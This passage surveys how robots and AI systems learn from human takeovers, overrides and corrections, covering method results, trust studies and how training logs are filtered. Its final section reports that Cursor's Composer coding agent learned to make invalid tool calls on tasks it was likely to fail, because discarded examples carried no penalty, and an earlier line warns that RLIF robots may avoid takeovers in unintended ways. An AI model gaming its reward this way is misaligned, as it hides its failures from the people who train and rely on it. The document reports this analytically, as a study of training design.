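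Expert Intervention Learning, which Jonathan Spencer and colleagues introduced in 2020, also learns from the periods when the person doesn't intervene. It treats these periods as a sign that the robot's actions were good enough, the moment of takeover as a sign that they no longer were, and the person's steering as an example of what to do. It then fits scores for actions that are consistent with all three. Each takeover therefore has more influence on what the system learns, assuming the person steps in promptly.

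All these methods work best with an expert whose actions are close to optimal. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) avoids relying on such an expert by using the takeover itself as the reward. In the simplest form, the robot receives −1 whenever the person steps in and 0 otherwise, and it learns through reinforcement learning to make takeovers rare. The person has to recognise trouble but doesn't have to be good at getting out of it, so the robot can end up more skilful than its supervisor. However, the robot may also learn to make takeovers rare in ways nobody wanted.

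### HIL-SERL and rewards for finished tasks

If a program can check whether the task succeeded, the robot doesn't have to learn from the takeovers alone. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) built such a system, HIL-SERL, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers in 2026 still use it as the standard comparison.

A person first spends about five minutes collecting images of finished and unfinished tasks to train a classifier that recognises success. The classifier's output is the only reward, apart from a small penalty in some tasks for needless use of the gripper. The person then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. After that, the robot practises while the person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck. The system keeps one store for demonstrations and another for practice. The robot's own actions go only into the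 practice store, while the person's takeovers go into both. Each round of training draws equally from the two stores, so the person's actions get extra weight without the robot having to copy them.

Luo and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on 12 tasks, including inserting a memory card into a computer and fitting a timing belt with two arms. It succeeded in all 100 attempts on every task. Training took between one and two and a half hours, except for the timing belt, which took six. The imitation baselines had an average success rate of 49.7%. On two tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, takeovers were impractical, so the baselines learned only from demonstrations. On the other ten, the baseline was HG-DAgger, which had a similar number of takeovers to HIL-SERL but an average success rate of 54%, so the way the system used the takeovers made a large difference.

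The takeovers were also essential for some tasks. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with ten times as many demonstrations, success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on a car dashboard task, though the pan-flipping robot still reached 100%.

In any system that combines takeovers with rewards for success, if the person repeatedly takes over for long stretches and finishes the task, the learner credits the robot's earlier actions with a success that the person produced. It then overestimates how well the robot was doing before the takeover, and training can become unstable. Short corrections, after which the robot has to finish by itself, avoid much of this.

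The perfect scores also depend on a narrow range of starting positions. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (*Mulligan*, 2026) tested HIL-SERL on a simulated task with a square nut. It succeeded 94% of the time when the nut started in a small area, but only 2% when the nut could start almost anywhere. A buyer who sees a 100% score should ask how much the starting conditions varied.

### What takeovers have achieved since 2025

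Most recent work applies these rules to *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. After training on demonstrations alone, such a model can usually do a task some of the time, and training on takeovers makes it more reliable. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), a two-armed robot's success rate at folding clothes rose from 58% to 74%, then 82%, then 93% over three rounds of DAgger. *Recova* (2026) reports that the average success rate rose from 23.8% to 77.5% on tasks such as stacking rings and packing a pencil box. When the robot learned to draw a mahjong tile, the operator took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth.

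More data of any kind would probably have helped, so these gains don't show that corrections are especially valuable. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) made a fairer comparison by matching the total number of episodes. Corrections beat extra demonstrations on all four tasks where a person could take over, at both data sizes tested.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, added a way to learn from failed attempts without copying them. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained a separate network to predict how many steps remained before the robot would finish. They labeled an action "positive" if it improved this forecast by more than a set threshold, and "negative" otherwise. The policy trained on all the actions, with the label as part of its input. When the robot was put to work, the engineers set the label to "positive".

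Amin and colleagues labelled every human correction "positive", regardless of the forecast, which they considered reasonable if experts always correct well. Their robot learned to assemble cardboard boxes over two rounds, each with 600 attempts on its own and 360 in which an operator could step in. It ended with a success rate of about 90% for both folding and labelling the box within ten minutes, and it doubled the number of boxes it finished per hour. They don't think corrections alone would have been enough, because taking over disrupts the robot's motion, operators are inconsistent, and a correction doesn't teach the robot to work faster. In a T-shirt task, the robot's success rate passed 90% after one round without any corrections.

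Supervisors can also focus on the situations where the robot often fails. Ankile and colleagues noticed that when a policy had an 86% success rate, 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions, so an operator who places the objects at random will mostly watch the robot succeed. Their method, Mulligan, restarts the robot from positions where it has just failed or that it has hardly tried. They combined this with a network that scores possible actions and was trained on failures as well as successes. Across three real tasks, the combination beat HG-DAgger by 10 to 34 percentage points in the final round. The evaluation was unusually careful, with 2,550 blinded test episodes. While the robot was learning, it and the operator together completed 98% of the supervised episodes.

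They also found that a correction can teach the robot to recover from a mistake without teaching it to avoid the mistake. If the robot drops an object and the operator picks it up, the robot learns to pick up dropped objects but not to hold on to them. So after a large mistake, the operator put everything back and demonstrated the whole task from the same starting position. Designers outside robotics could borrow this idea by asking the person, after a bad failure, what the system should have done several steps earlier.

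A robot's unassisted successes are like silent approvals, and the evidence on copying them is mixed. Ankile and colleagues found that adding them to the examples for imitation lowered the success rate, but *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) relies on them. After initial training with demonstrations and HG-DAgger, up to 96 robots shared their successful runs. Whenever a robot failed, the training process took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end of the failed run, searched the successful runs for similar moments, and trained more often on what the robots had done there. Success at a phone-packaging task rose from 79.2% to 98.3% without new corrections, though people still labelled each run as a success or failure and reset the scene. The selection may explain the different results, because copying every success mostly repeats what the robot can already do, while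 this method concentrates on moments like those that preceded a failure.

### Comparing the robot's action with the person's

Robotics has methods closely related to the preference rule that Singh and colleagues propose for clinicians, and these methods do have test results. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) introduces PACT, which tries to identify when the robot was already doing badly before a takeover. It then lowers the inflated value that the learner would otherwise give to the robot's actions. On five real tasks, PACT averaged 82.5% success, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. Training took 63 minutes per task, compared with 81 for HIL-SERL, and the intervention rate was 32%, compared with 47%. The advantage was largest on an assembly task, where PACT's success rate was 62.5% and HIL-SERL's was 10%.

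*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) combines preference learning with earlier takeovers. With 20 initial demonstrations and only five correction episodes, its method succeeded in 68% of attempts at a carrot-cooking task, against 48% for HG-DAgger. With 10 or 30 initial demonstrations, the two methods tied. The methods also differ in learning rule and moment of takeover, so the comparison only modestly supports preference learning itself.

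When the expert takes over can greatly affect what the robot learns. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) tested this in a drawer-opening task, changing only the time of takeover and keeping the amount of expert data constant. The robot later succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when the expert had waited until step 80. An expert who steps in at the start is just giving another demonstration, and the robot never shows where it goes wrong. An expert who waits too long can only teach it to recover. The best time seems to be shortly before a mistake, but this is hard to judge because the expert can't be sure that the robot is about to make one.

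### How good are the person's actions?

Copying a takeover, labelling it "positive" and ranking it above the robot's action all assume that the person did better than the robot would have. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested this with eight people experienced in steering robots, who each supervised three simulated tasks. The researchers scored every action against a reference for how well it served the task. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

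People mostly stepped in when the robot had stalled, so their timing was informative even when their steering was poor. Part of the result may come from scoring each action separately, because backing away from an obstacle looks worse for a moment and better a few seconds later. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat every replacement action as correct. *Q-OIL* uses corrections as guidance that the learner can depart from. *ROVE* (2026) treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad, because these robots are hard to steer remotely.

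Better instructions to operators can improve their corrections. *RaC* (2025) has the operator first return the robot to a position from which it has succeeded before, and then continue the task, so the robot learns both how to recover and how to carry on. Policies trained this way were better at hanging shirts, sealing airtight lids and packing takeaway boxes than policies trained on HG-DAgger-style takeovers.

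### How much human time it takes

Researchers report success rates much more consistently than working hours. *Zetta-RSR* (2026) is one of the few papers to count hours. Recording 300 demonstrations took 32 person-hours, or more than six minutes each. One person then supervised 600 real runs on four robots in 6 to 8.5 hours, depending on the method and model, which is less than a minute per run. The count includes time spent only watching but excludes the work of preparing simulations. Supervision took less time per run largely because one person could oversee several robots, but this also weakens the veto, since nobody can watch four robots closely at once.

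Software can reduce the work further by deciding when help is needed. *UniIntervene* (2026) cut human interventions by 57% compared with HIL-SERL on five real tasks and raised average success by 8.6%. In *DexHiL* (2026), a robot hand pulled out a tissue in 19 of 20 attempts and grasped a plush toy in 13 of 20, compared with 16 and 4 for plain DAgger. DexHiL took 13 minutes of human labour, a saving of 35%. With 20 attempts per task, luck could explain the difference on the tissue but not the one on the toy.

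The choice among takeover methods depends mostly on whether success is easy to measure. If it isn't, copying a skilled operator's corrections is the simplest option and often works well. In *PathTime-VLA* (2026), demonstrations followed by DAgger gave 57 successes in 60 attempts. Adding reinforcement learning raised that to 58 and mainly made the robot faster. If a program can recognise success and the operator's steering is clumsy, reinforcement learning can help more, because the robot can keep what worked and drop the rest.

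## How people and such systems perform together

A supervised system can perform well because it has learned its task or because its supervisor keeps catching its mistakes. To tell which, we have to measure both how good the executed actions are while the person has the veto and how good the proposals would be if nobody stepped in. These measurements can move in opposite directions. Suppose a system proposes the right action 70% of the time, and its supervisor catches and corrects 90% of the errors. Then 97% of the executed actions are right. A year later, the system proposes the right action 90% of the time, but the supervisor has relaxed and catches only half of the errors, so only 95% of the executed actions are right.

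Many studies also ask people how much they trust the system. Trust affects whether people use a system at all, but it often does not rise and fall with either kind of performance.

### Teaching a simulated robot to bake a cake

The kitchen study separates the first two measurements fairly cleanly. Senft and colleagues compared SPARC with an older method by Thomaz and Breazeal. In the older method, the teacher moves a slider to reward or punish the robot's last action and can click on an object to direct the robot's attention to it.

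Forty people took part, most of whom knew little about machine learning or robots. Half started with SPARC and half with the feedback method, and everyone taught the robot three times with each. A session ended when the teacher declared the robot ready, or after 25 minutes. The robot then made one attempt with the teacher's controls switched off, and scored a point for each of the recipe's six steps it completed. This task score measures the learned policy alone, while the number of cakes ruined during teaching measures performance under supervision.

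SPARC did better on both. Task scores were significantly higher with SPARC whichever method people used first. Most robots either finished the cake or did not complete a single step. In the last SPARC session, the median score in both groups was the full six points, and the median number of failures during teaching was zero. With the feedback method, only five participants (12.5%) taught the whole recipe.

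SPARC did not always produce a robot that could work alone. Senft and colleagues count 79 successful SPARC trials. If each of the 120 sessions was one trial, about a third of the robots failed once the teacher could no longer help.

The table gives the median teaching time in minutes.

| Session with the method | SPARC, used first | SPARC, used second | Feedback, used first | Feedback, used second |
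|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.0 | 4.0 | 16.3 | 9.4 |
| Second | 3.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Third | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 3.0 |

Teaching time fell with both methods, probably for different reasons. People using SPARC kept succeeding and took less time to do so, while people using the feedback method kept failing, and Senft and colleagues suspect that they lost the motivation to spend longer trying. Shorter teaching time therefore doesn't show progress by itself.

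The participants also found SPARC less tiring, according to the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on effort, frustration and similar demands. For the first system used, the average workload was 8.95 with SPARC and 12.9 with feedback. After the groups swapped systems, the gap widened to 7.44 against 13.9, perhaps because people could now compare the two. Of the 40 participants, 38 preferred the SPARC robot, and half of all participants mentioned control when explaining their choice. Ten people nevertheless thought the feedback method was more natural, one of them because the robot was hard to control.

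It is less clear how much of this success is due to the veto, because the two methods also differed in other ways. A SPARC teacher could command any action, including a move to another part of the kitchen, while a teacher using feedback could only point at objects in front of the robot. Senft and colleagues also had to rebuild the older method without its source code. No longer spreading credit from a finished cake back to earlier steps may have hurt the feedback method more, since its teachers could not command the right sequence.

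In Thomaz and Breazeal's own study, only one participant in 13 failed. Those participants knew more about machine learning, and Senft and colleagues think their own novices failed largely because they did not reward correct actions consistently. The expert they tested succeeded with both methods, taking four and a half minutes with feedback and 36 seconds with SPARC. Senft and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence that beginners teach better by correcting than by scoring, but weaker evidence that scoring can't work.

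The task was also easy in one respect, because the simulated kitchen always responds to the same action in the same way. A robot that replays a successful sequence will therefore bake another cake. Senft and colleagues acknowledge the argument that this requires no learning algorithm, but reply that learning removed detours from the teacher's demonstrations and let the robot continue from any point in the sequence. Learning also adapted the robot's behaviour to the person, since the successful trials contained 47 different ways of baking the cake. These results do not show what the robot would do in situations its teacher had not met, which are common in a classroom.

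### A robot tutor in two primary schools

In the school study, Senft and colleagues tested SPARC with 75 children aged eight to ten at two primary schools in Plymouth. Each child played four rounds of the food game with a robot beside the screen. For 25 children, the teacher supervised the robot while it learned. For another 25, the robot used the finished policy without supervision. The remaining 25 had a passive robot that gave instructions but no help during play.

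The teacher, a psychology doctoral student who later became a co-author, did not know the hypotheses or how the learning program worked. She practised with two children, then the researchers erased what the robot had learned and began the study. The teaching took a little over three hours in total.

The researchers counted how many of the 25 correct pairings of an animal with its food each child found in a round, and timed how long the child kept the animals alive. They compared the groups using *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times more likely if the groups differ than if they don't. Senft and colleagues treat values above 3 as strong evidence of a difference, values below one third as evidence of no difference, and values in between as inconclusive.

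| Comparison | Correct pairings found | Length of game |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised robot and passive robot | 512 | 118 |
| Autonomous robot and passive robot | 246 | 2.9 |
| Supervised robot and autonomous robot | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Children found more pairings with either active robot than with the passive one, and the active robot seemed to help about as much on its own as with the teacher. The evidence that it also made games last longer is weaker. Unfed animals died after two and a quarter minutes, and many children's games lasted no longer than that, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

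The large Bayes factors in the table probably overstate the evidence. When Senft and colleagues tested all three groups together, the Bayes factor for the effect of the robot was 5.8 for pairings and 1.0 for game length. The drop from 512 to 5.8 is suspicious. The pairwise comparisons may have treated each child's four rounds as if they came from separate children, which would inflate the Bayes factor. The evidence that the active robots helped with pairings is decent, but much weaker than a factor of 512.

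The children did not learn more. Senft and colleagues tested each child's knowledge of the food web before, during and after the game, and calculated the share of the missing knowledge that the child had gained:

learning gain = (final score − first score) / (maximum score − first score)

The average gain was 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.14 with the autonomous one. The Bayes factor was 0.15, which favours no effect. The children learned from playing the game, but the robot's help added nothing measurable, even though leading a child to more correct pairings should help the child remember them. Perhaps four short rounds were too few, or children remember a pairing better when they find it without a hint. A supervisor watching the screen would have seen the robot helping, because the benefit appeared in the game and was absent only from the test.

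The autonomous robot partly copied the teacher. It used only kinds of action she had used, and its timing matched hers. For instance, after a child fed an animal, it waited about as long as she did before praising the child. But it praised, encouraged and reminded at different rates than she did. Senft and colleagues suspect this comes from how the program searches its memory, because some stored examples resemble many situations and so get used too often.

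### Why the teacher kept rejecting good proposals

The numbers of proposals the teacher accepted, proposals she rejected and actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant across the 25 children, although the researchers had expected her to accept more proposals as the robot improved. The child's place in the sequence accounted for only 2% of the variation in accepted proposals.

Her diary suggests that the robot had not stopped learning, although a flat line like this would normally suggest that it had. In the first three sessions she concentrated on getting the robot to behave properly and paid little attention to what it proposed. By the third she had written, "I'm dismissing robot's suggestion more than I actually want to." From about the fourth session she looked at the proposals more, but found the robot "a bit overwhelming". In the sixth she rejected many proposals because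 she wanted to slow the game, not because the actions were wrong. From about the twelfth she began to trust the robot, though never completely, and noted several times that she was letting it do more.

The log does not show that increase. Near the end, she said controlling the robot was really easy and added, "I still tend not to let it carry out its suggested actions", even valid ones.

It made sense for her to reject proposals by default, both because they came so fast and because it was safer. If she rejected a good one, she could choose the same action herself a moment later without anyone noticing, whereas accepting a bad one would make the robot do something odd in front of a child. By the time the robot's proposals had improved, rejecting them had become a habit.

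Meanwhile, she reported that her workload was falling and had started typing her observations on a laptop during sessions, although she was giving the robot as many instructions as before. Perceived workload and the number of instructions are therefore also separate measurements, and a study that reports only one can be misleading.

The autonomous sessions show that the override rate can be a very poor measure of how good a policy is. By the 25th child, the teacher was still rejecting proposals about as often as at the start. The researchers then replaced her with a program that accepted every proposal, and the children did about as well in the game as under her supervision. An engineer waiting for her override rate to fall would have concluded that the robot was not ready.

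A more basic gap is that the study compared the learned policy only with a robot that gave no help at all. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a random or handwritten policy might have done just as well. If a robot that offers hints and praise at random intervals also leads children to more pairings, the teacher's three hours of work added very little. The study had only one teacher, so it also can't show whether another person would have taught as well, or would have handed control to the robot sooner.

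### A fitness coach and a hand-written rival

Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020) later supplied part of the missing comparison in *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot*. They adapted the school robot's learning method for a robot that coached people through Couch to 5km on a treadmill. This British health service programme builds up from short runs to half an hour of running in 27 sessions over nine weeks.

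The programme fixed when people ran and walked. The robot had to learn what to say to each person in between, such as a joke, praise, sympathy or a push to speed up. A professional fitness instructor supervised it from a tablet, with much the same choices as the teacher in the school study. Once he was confident in the robot, he could let it act on its own.

The instructor had also helped to design the robot, in six meetings totalling 12.5 hours. He and the researchers chose its actions and the 20 facts about each person and session that it could use, including heart rate, speed and personality scores. The system was therefore built on his knowledge well before the first override. A team that skips this stage may not get the same results from the veto alone.

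Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan (2021), in *LEADOR*, report that the taught robot compared well with one that followed rules designed by an expert, an approach they regard as the next-best way to give a robot such expertise. Their suggested explanation draws on an earlier study, in which therapists told Winkle that their moment-to-moment behaviour depended so much on the individual client that it was hard to turn into clear rules. A person can often recognise the right remark in the moment without being able to say in advance when it will be right, and an override captures that kind of judgement.

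The school study lacked this comparison, and the result favours learning. But the comparison involved ten people at a gym and one instructor, the researchers who reported it had built the method, and no one has yet tested a random policy.

### Does correcting a system make people trust it?

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people trusted a system less when they could correct it. One might expect them to trust it more, since they have some control over it and can watch it improve.

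The researchers showed 153 people 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes drawn around faces that a program had supposedly identified. One group corrected the boxes and believed that the program was learning from them between rounds. The other group only marked each result as right or wrong, and was told the answers would go to the researchers. In fact, the researchers had drawn the boxes by hand without any program. They included mistakes in 18 of the 90 pictures and arranged them so that accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%.

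People who corrected the boxes trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose, seemingly in response to their corrections. They noticed the improvement but did not trust the program more for it. Honeycutt and colleagues think people remember errors they correct because fixing a wrong picture takes more work than glancing at a right one. The effect on trust was small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

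That finding has since become less certain. In July 2026, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan published *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, an expanded version of the study with accuracy fixed at 80%. It separated the work of correcting from the belief that the program was learning, which the first study had combined. The belief had no significant effect on any measure. Correcting had no significant effect on trust, and its effect on estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance. People who corrected the boxes did perceive a larger decline in the program's performance. According to the abstract, feedback lowered trust, but the results for this experiment don't support that. The new analysis also reused data from two groups in the first study, so it is not an independent check.

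Two further experiments used a task with more room for opinion. People saw textbook passages, a program's guess at whether each came from a history or a computer science book, and the five words that contributed most to the guess. One group only looked at these, a second corrected the guess and rated the words, and a third also chose better words. Giving feedback had no effect on people's trust in the program or their estimates of its accuracy.

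| Task | People | Effect of correcting on trust | Estimated accuracy over time, at a constant 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, expanded study | 107 | Not significant | Fell |
| Textbooks, online workers | 144 | Not significant | Rose |
| Textbooks, students | 94 | Not significant | Rose |

The last column is the most useful result for anyone who plans to survey their users. All three programs were right 80% of the time in every round, but people thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to subjectivity, since a missed face is plainly a mistake, while a questionable choice of words leads people to consider why the program made it. That is plausible, but the text classifier also showed reasons for its guesses and the face detector did not, so the experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

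None of these people had a full veto. A wrongly drawn box had no consequences, so their corrections prevented nothing. They also had to respond to every item, whereas a supervisor under a delay design can let the good ones pass. The programs never changed, so any loss of trust may have been a sensible reaction to correcting a system that kept making the same mistakes, and may not show how people would react to one that learns.

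### When the system really learns from the person

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested a system that did learn in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*. Twelve engineering students searched simulated buildings for threats. At each of 40 sites per mission, a program recommended sending an armoured robot in first, which protects the soldier but takes time, or going in without it. The student made the final choice every time, so this was a full veto with explicit approval.

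The program tried to work out how much each student valued the soldier's health compared with saving time. To do so, it had to allow for the possibility that a student who accepts a recommendation is merely going along with it. Bhat and colleagues assume that the student simply follows the recommendation with a probability equal to their current trust, *t*, and otherwise chooses according to their own preferences. If those preferences would lead to the recommended action with probability *q*, then

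P(accept) = *t* + (1 − *t*)*q*, and P(override) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*).

A student whose trust is 0.6 accepts a recommendation 96% of the time if it suits their preferences (*q* = 0.9) and 64% of the time if it goes against them (*q* = 0.1). An acceptance is therefore only one and a half times as likely in the first case as in the second, so it is weak evidence that the recommendation was welcome. It becomes weaker still as trust rises. An override is nine times as likely in the second case (36% against 4%), so a single override is strong evidence that the recommendation was unwelcome.

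Each student worked with three versions of the program. One assumed that the student shared its priorities. Another learned the student's priorities and used them to predict the student's behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own. The third learned the student's priorities and based its recommendations on them. After the mission, students trusted the third version significantly more than either of the others, and they also agreed with its recommendations most often.

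This suggests that people's trust rises when their overrides visibly change what the system does, and that a system achieves much less if it learns about people but doesn't act on what it learns. But the sample is small, and all the students came from one college. The benefit must also depend on how far the program's fixed priorities were from what the students wanted, since a badly chosen starting point makes any adaptation look good. Bhat and colleagues report trust and agreement, not how many soldiers were hurt or how long the missions took. A program that recommends what people would have done anyway will score well on agreement even if it doesn't help them decide better.

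### Editing a teammate's policy

An override changes one action, and any general lesson has to come from training. The person could instead change the policy directly, as Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) tried in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*. They used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and serve as many soups as they can before time runs out.

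One cook was a person and the other a program. In most versions, the program's policy was a *decision tree*, a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the kitchen that ends in an action such as fetching an onion. Fifty people played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the cooks to pass things to each other. In the other they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients, which were easier to make together, earned more points. The researchers divided the players into five groups of ten:

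| Group | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|
| Editing | The player could rewrite the program's tree |
| Retuning | The program trained for five minutes on the player's recent games, then showed its new tree |
| Viewing | The player saw the tree, which never changed |
| Hidden tree | Nothing, and the player never saw the tree |
| Neural network | Nothing, and the teammate was a stronger program without a readable policy |

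In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, players who could edit the tree did better than those who could only look at it. Those who could only look did not do measurably better than those who couldn't see it. The editing and retuning groups improved significantly over the four rounds, while the groups with fixed teammates did not. In the kitchen with the barrier, no group improved significantly, and scores in the editing group fell at first, then recovered. A few editors ended up scoring higher than anyone playing with the neural network.

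On the whole, though, people performed better with the neural network. That group outperformed every other group in the barrier kitchen and all but the editing group in the optional kitchen. Much of this advantage existed before people played. With a simulated partner in the optional kitchen, the neural network averaged 295 points and the tree 171. Players who could edit the tree had three breaks between rounds to close that gap, and some closed more of it than others. Those who already knew about decision trees improved more, and ratings of the editing screen ranged from good to very poor.

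No group came close to the best simple strategy either. In the optional kitchen, two cooks that Paleja and colleagues programmed to share ingredients by fixed rules scored 408 points. Two cooks with fixed rules for working separately scored 306, more than the neural network did in simulation. The school study left out this kind of hand-written comparison, which here beat all the learned policies, with and without human help. A simple version is worth writing before building a learning system, because it may be good enough.

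The players' ratings followed the scores only loosely. In the barrier kitchen, the neural network scored significantly higher than every alternative, yet players rated all five teammates about the same. In the optional kitchen, they found the editable teammate more fluent to work with than the one that retuned itself, even though both improved. They trusted the neural network more than the retuned program, but did not rate it significantly differently from the one they had edited. People may think better of a teammate than its score justifies when they can change it, although with ten people per group the study could easily have missed a difference.

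Editing also can't replace a veto. The players could change the tree only between rounds, so they couldn't stop the program from making a bad move during the game. This doesn't matter in a cooking game, but a designer of a riskier system could offer both a veto to block the current action and an editable rule to change later ones.

### Robots that people correct by hand

Few experiments with physical robots measure both the learning and the supervisor's experience. *SARI* (2022) describes a robot arm that people steered with a joystick while it tried to infer their intended task from their movements. When a task was new, the robot left the steering to them. After three to six repetitions, it recognised the task and took over part of the work. For each of the three objects people reached for, their effort differed significantly between the three control methods tested. People also reported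 that the robot got better at helping, and one said that by the end it moved in the right direction without their assistance.

*MILE* (2025) reports a study closer to the takeover methods used in robotics. Each participant first watched three attempts by a robot's initial policy. They then supervised five more, taking over whenever they liked, and the researchers retrained the robot on those five attempts. Most participants rated the robot's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

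Ratings like these are weak evidence on their own, since Honeycutt's readers of textbook passages also reported improvement even though their program had not changed. The measurements of effort in *SARI* are more convincing, because pushing the joystick less indicates that people need to do less.

Success rates also don't measure how much effort takeovers require. *Q-OIL* compared people's takeovers with their ordinary demonstrations in a simulation study, measuring each against the shortest way to finish the task. Takeovers were less efficient for all eight participants. This is unsurprising, since people start a demonstration from a convenient position but take over from wherever the robot got stuck. A supervised robot can therefore succeed every time and still waste a good deal of its supervisor's effort.

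Supervisors often have other work to do. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) tested people who had to sort objects while monitoring an exploring robot, either with no alerts, with alerts triggered by a fixed threshold, or with alerts from a policy that had learned when the robot was unlikely to recover alone. Without alerts, people mostly relied on visible signs of trouble, such as the robot slowing down, standing still or retracing its path. The learned policy interrupted people less often than the threshold did. It also gave better task performance and the lowest workload of the three conditions.

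The supervisors did better with less effort, but a survey about trust would not have shown this. Neither their trust nor their ratings of how useful the alerts were differed significantly between the conditions.

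## What is lost when the system learns only from accepted decisions

Most training processes use only part of the override log and may leave out most of its evidence about the system's errors. In a hypothetical log of 1,000 proposals, 600 concern easy cases, of which 30 are wrong, and 400 concern hard cases, of which 200 are wrong. The person overrides 80% of the wrong proposals in each group, always chooses the right replacement, and never overrides a good proposal.

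The person therefore makes 24 overrides in easy cases and 160 in hard ones, and misses 46 errors, 40 of them in hard cases. Four filters turn this log into four different training sets:

| What the training process keeps | Examples | Share from hard cases | Examples showing a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every executed action | 1,000 | 40% | 46 (4.6%) |
| Approved proposals only | 816 | 29% | 46 (5.6%) |
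| Every override | 184 | 87% | 0 |
| Overrides that a reviewer admits | 102 | 78% | 0 |

Only 5.6% of the approved proposals are wrong, compared with 23% of all the system's proposals, so judging the system by its approved proposals understates its error rate. Training on them is worse than the 5.6% suggests, because they never show the right action for a situation the system got wrong. Of the 230 such situations, the approved proposals cover only 46, all with the wrong action. Collecting more data of the same kind won't help.

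Training on every override gives the learner 184 examples of the right action. But 87% of these examples come from hard cases, which make up only 40% of the work, and none of the 770 correct proposals are included. Because the original proposal was wrong in every example, the learner may start changing proposals that were correct.

The last row adds a reviewer who must confirm each override before it enters the training data. The reviewer admits 22 of the 24 overrides in easy cases, which are simple to confirm. In hard cases, the right answer is less obvious and the person may have acted on something that the record doesn't contain, so the reviewer admits only 80 of the 160. All 160 were correct, so the check keeps 80 correct overrides out of the training data. The overall admission rate of 55% hides the difference between easy and hard cases, so a team that uses such a check should calculate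 the rate separately for each type of case.

### What it costs to ignore a rejection

SPARC learns only from the executed action, so a proposal keeps its score when the teacher overrides it. If each update moves a score one tenth of the way towards the reward, then with the rewards Senft and colleagues used, a wrong action that the teacher has failed to stop three times has a score of 0.068. The teacher must correct it twice before the right action scores higher, because the first correction raises the right action's score only to 0.05.

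Now suppose the program also gives the rejected action a reward of −0.25. After the first correction, its score is

0.068 + 0.1(−0.25 − 0.068) = 0.036,

which is below 0.05, so one correction is enough. The penalty saves more work when the error has slipped through more often:

| Times the error slipped through | Corrections needed without a penalty | Corrections needed with a penalty of −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
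| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 |
| So many that its score is almost 0.25 | 7 | 3 |

The more times a person has to correct an error, the more likely they are to miss it at least once. A person who catches 80% of errors has a 41% chance of catching four in a row, compared with 64% for two.

The penalty also makes the robot respond faster to bad overrides. If the action with a score of 0.068 was right, a single mistaken override would make the robot switch to the wrong action. When the classroom teacher told the robot to wait, a penalty would have counted against praise that was only too early. A designer who expects such overrides can use a smaller penalty. In the three-miss example, any penalty above about 0.11 would be enough.

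In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) built a method that gives high values to the actions a person demonstrates and low values to the actions that made the person step in. The learning algorithm then spreads these values to the system's unlabelled experience. In experiments with people, systems trained this way learned several control tasks, including driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

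The system can also store the rejected behaviour next to its replacement. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes a robot that records the path it had planned, the moment when the person stepped in, and the corrected path. Training turns these records into pairs in which one stretch of movement is better than another, which would be impossible if the log held only the corrected path. Training on such comparisons from 876 real-user corrections was effective, and it didn't require assuming that any correction was the best possible.

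### Two incidents at Cursor

When training discards failures, the model can learn to fail in the way that gets discarded. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that this happened to Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request.

Cursor trains Composer on its users' responses. Engineers release a version, collect billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from its use, and turn users' responses into rewards. Training adjusts all the model's weights, and the engineers test the new version for regressions before releasing it. One round takes about five hours. In a comparison with live users, this training raised the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Users may take up to an hour to respond to an edit, so their control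 over Composer is looser than a veto on every action.

The first incident involved the tool calls that Composer often has to make, for example to read a file. Some of these calls are invalid, and the training process originally discarded those examples. The model then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because an invalid call never earned a negative reward.

This happens because a discarded example adds nothing to the average in the policy gradient formula, exactly like an example with a reward of zero. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a proper attempt earns −0.4 on average, so a broken call, which is discarded and counts as 0, is the better choice. Cursor's Tab model makes no suggestion for the same reason when a programmer is unlikely to accept one, but its designers intended this.

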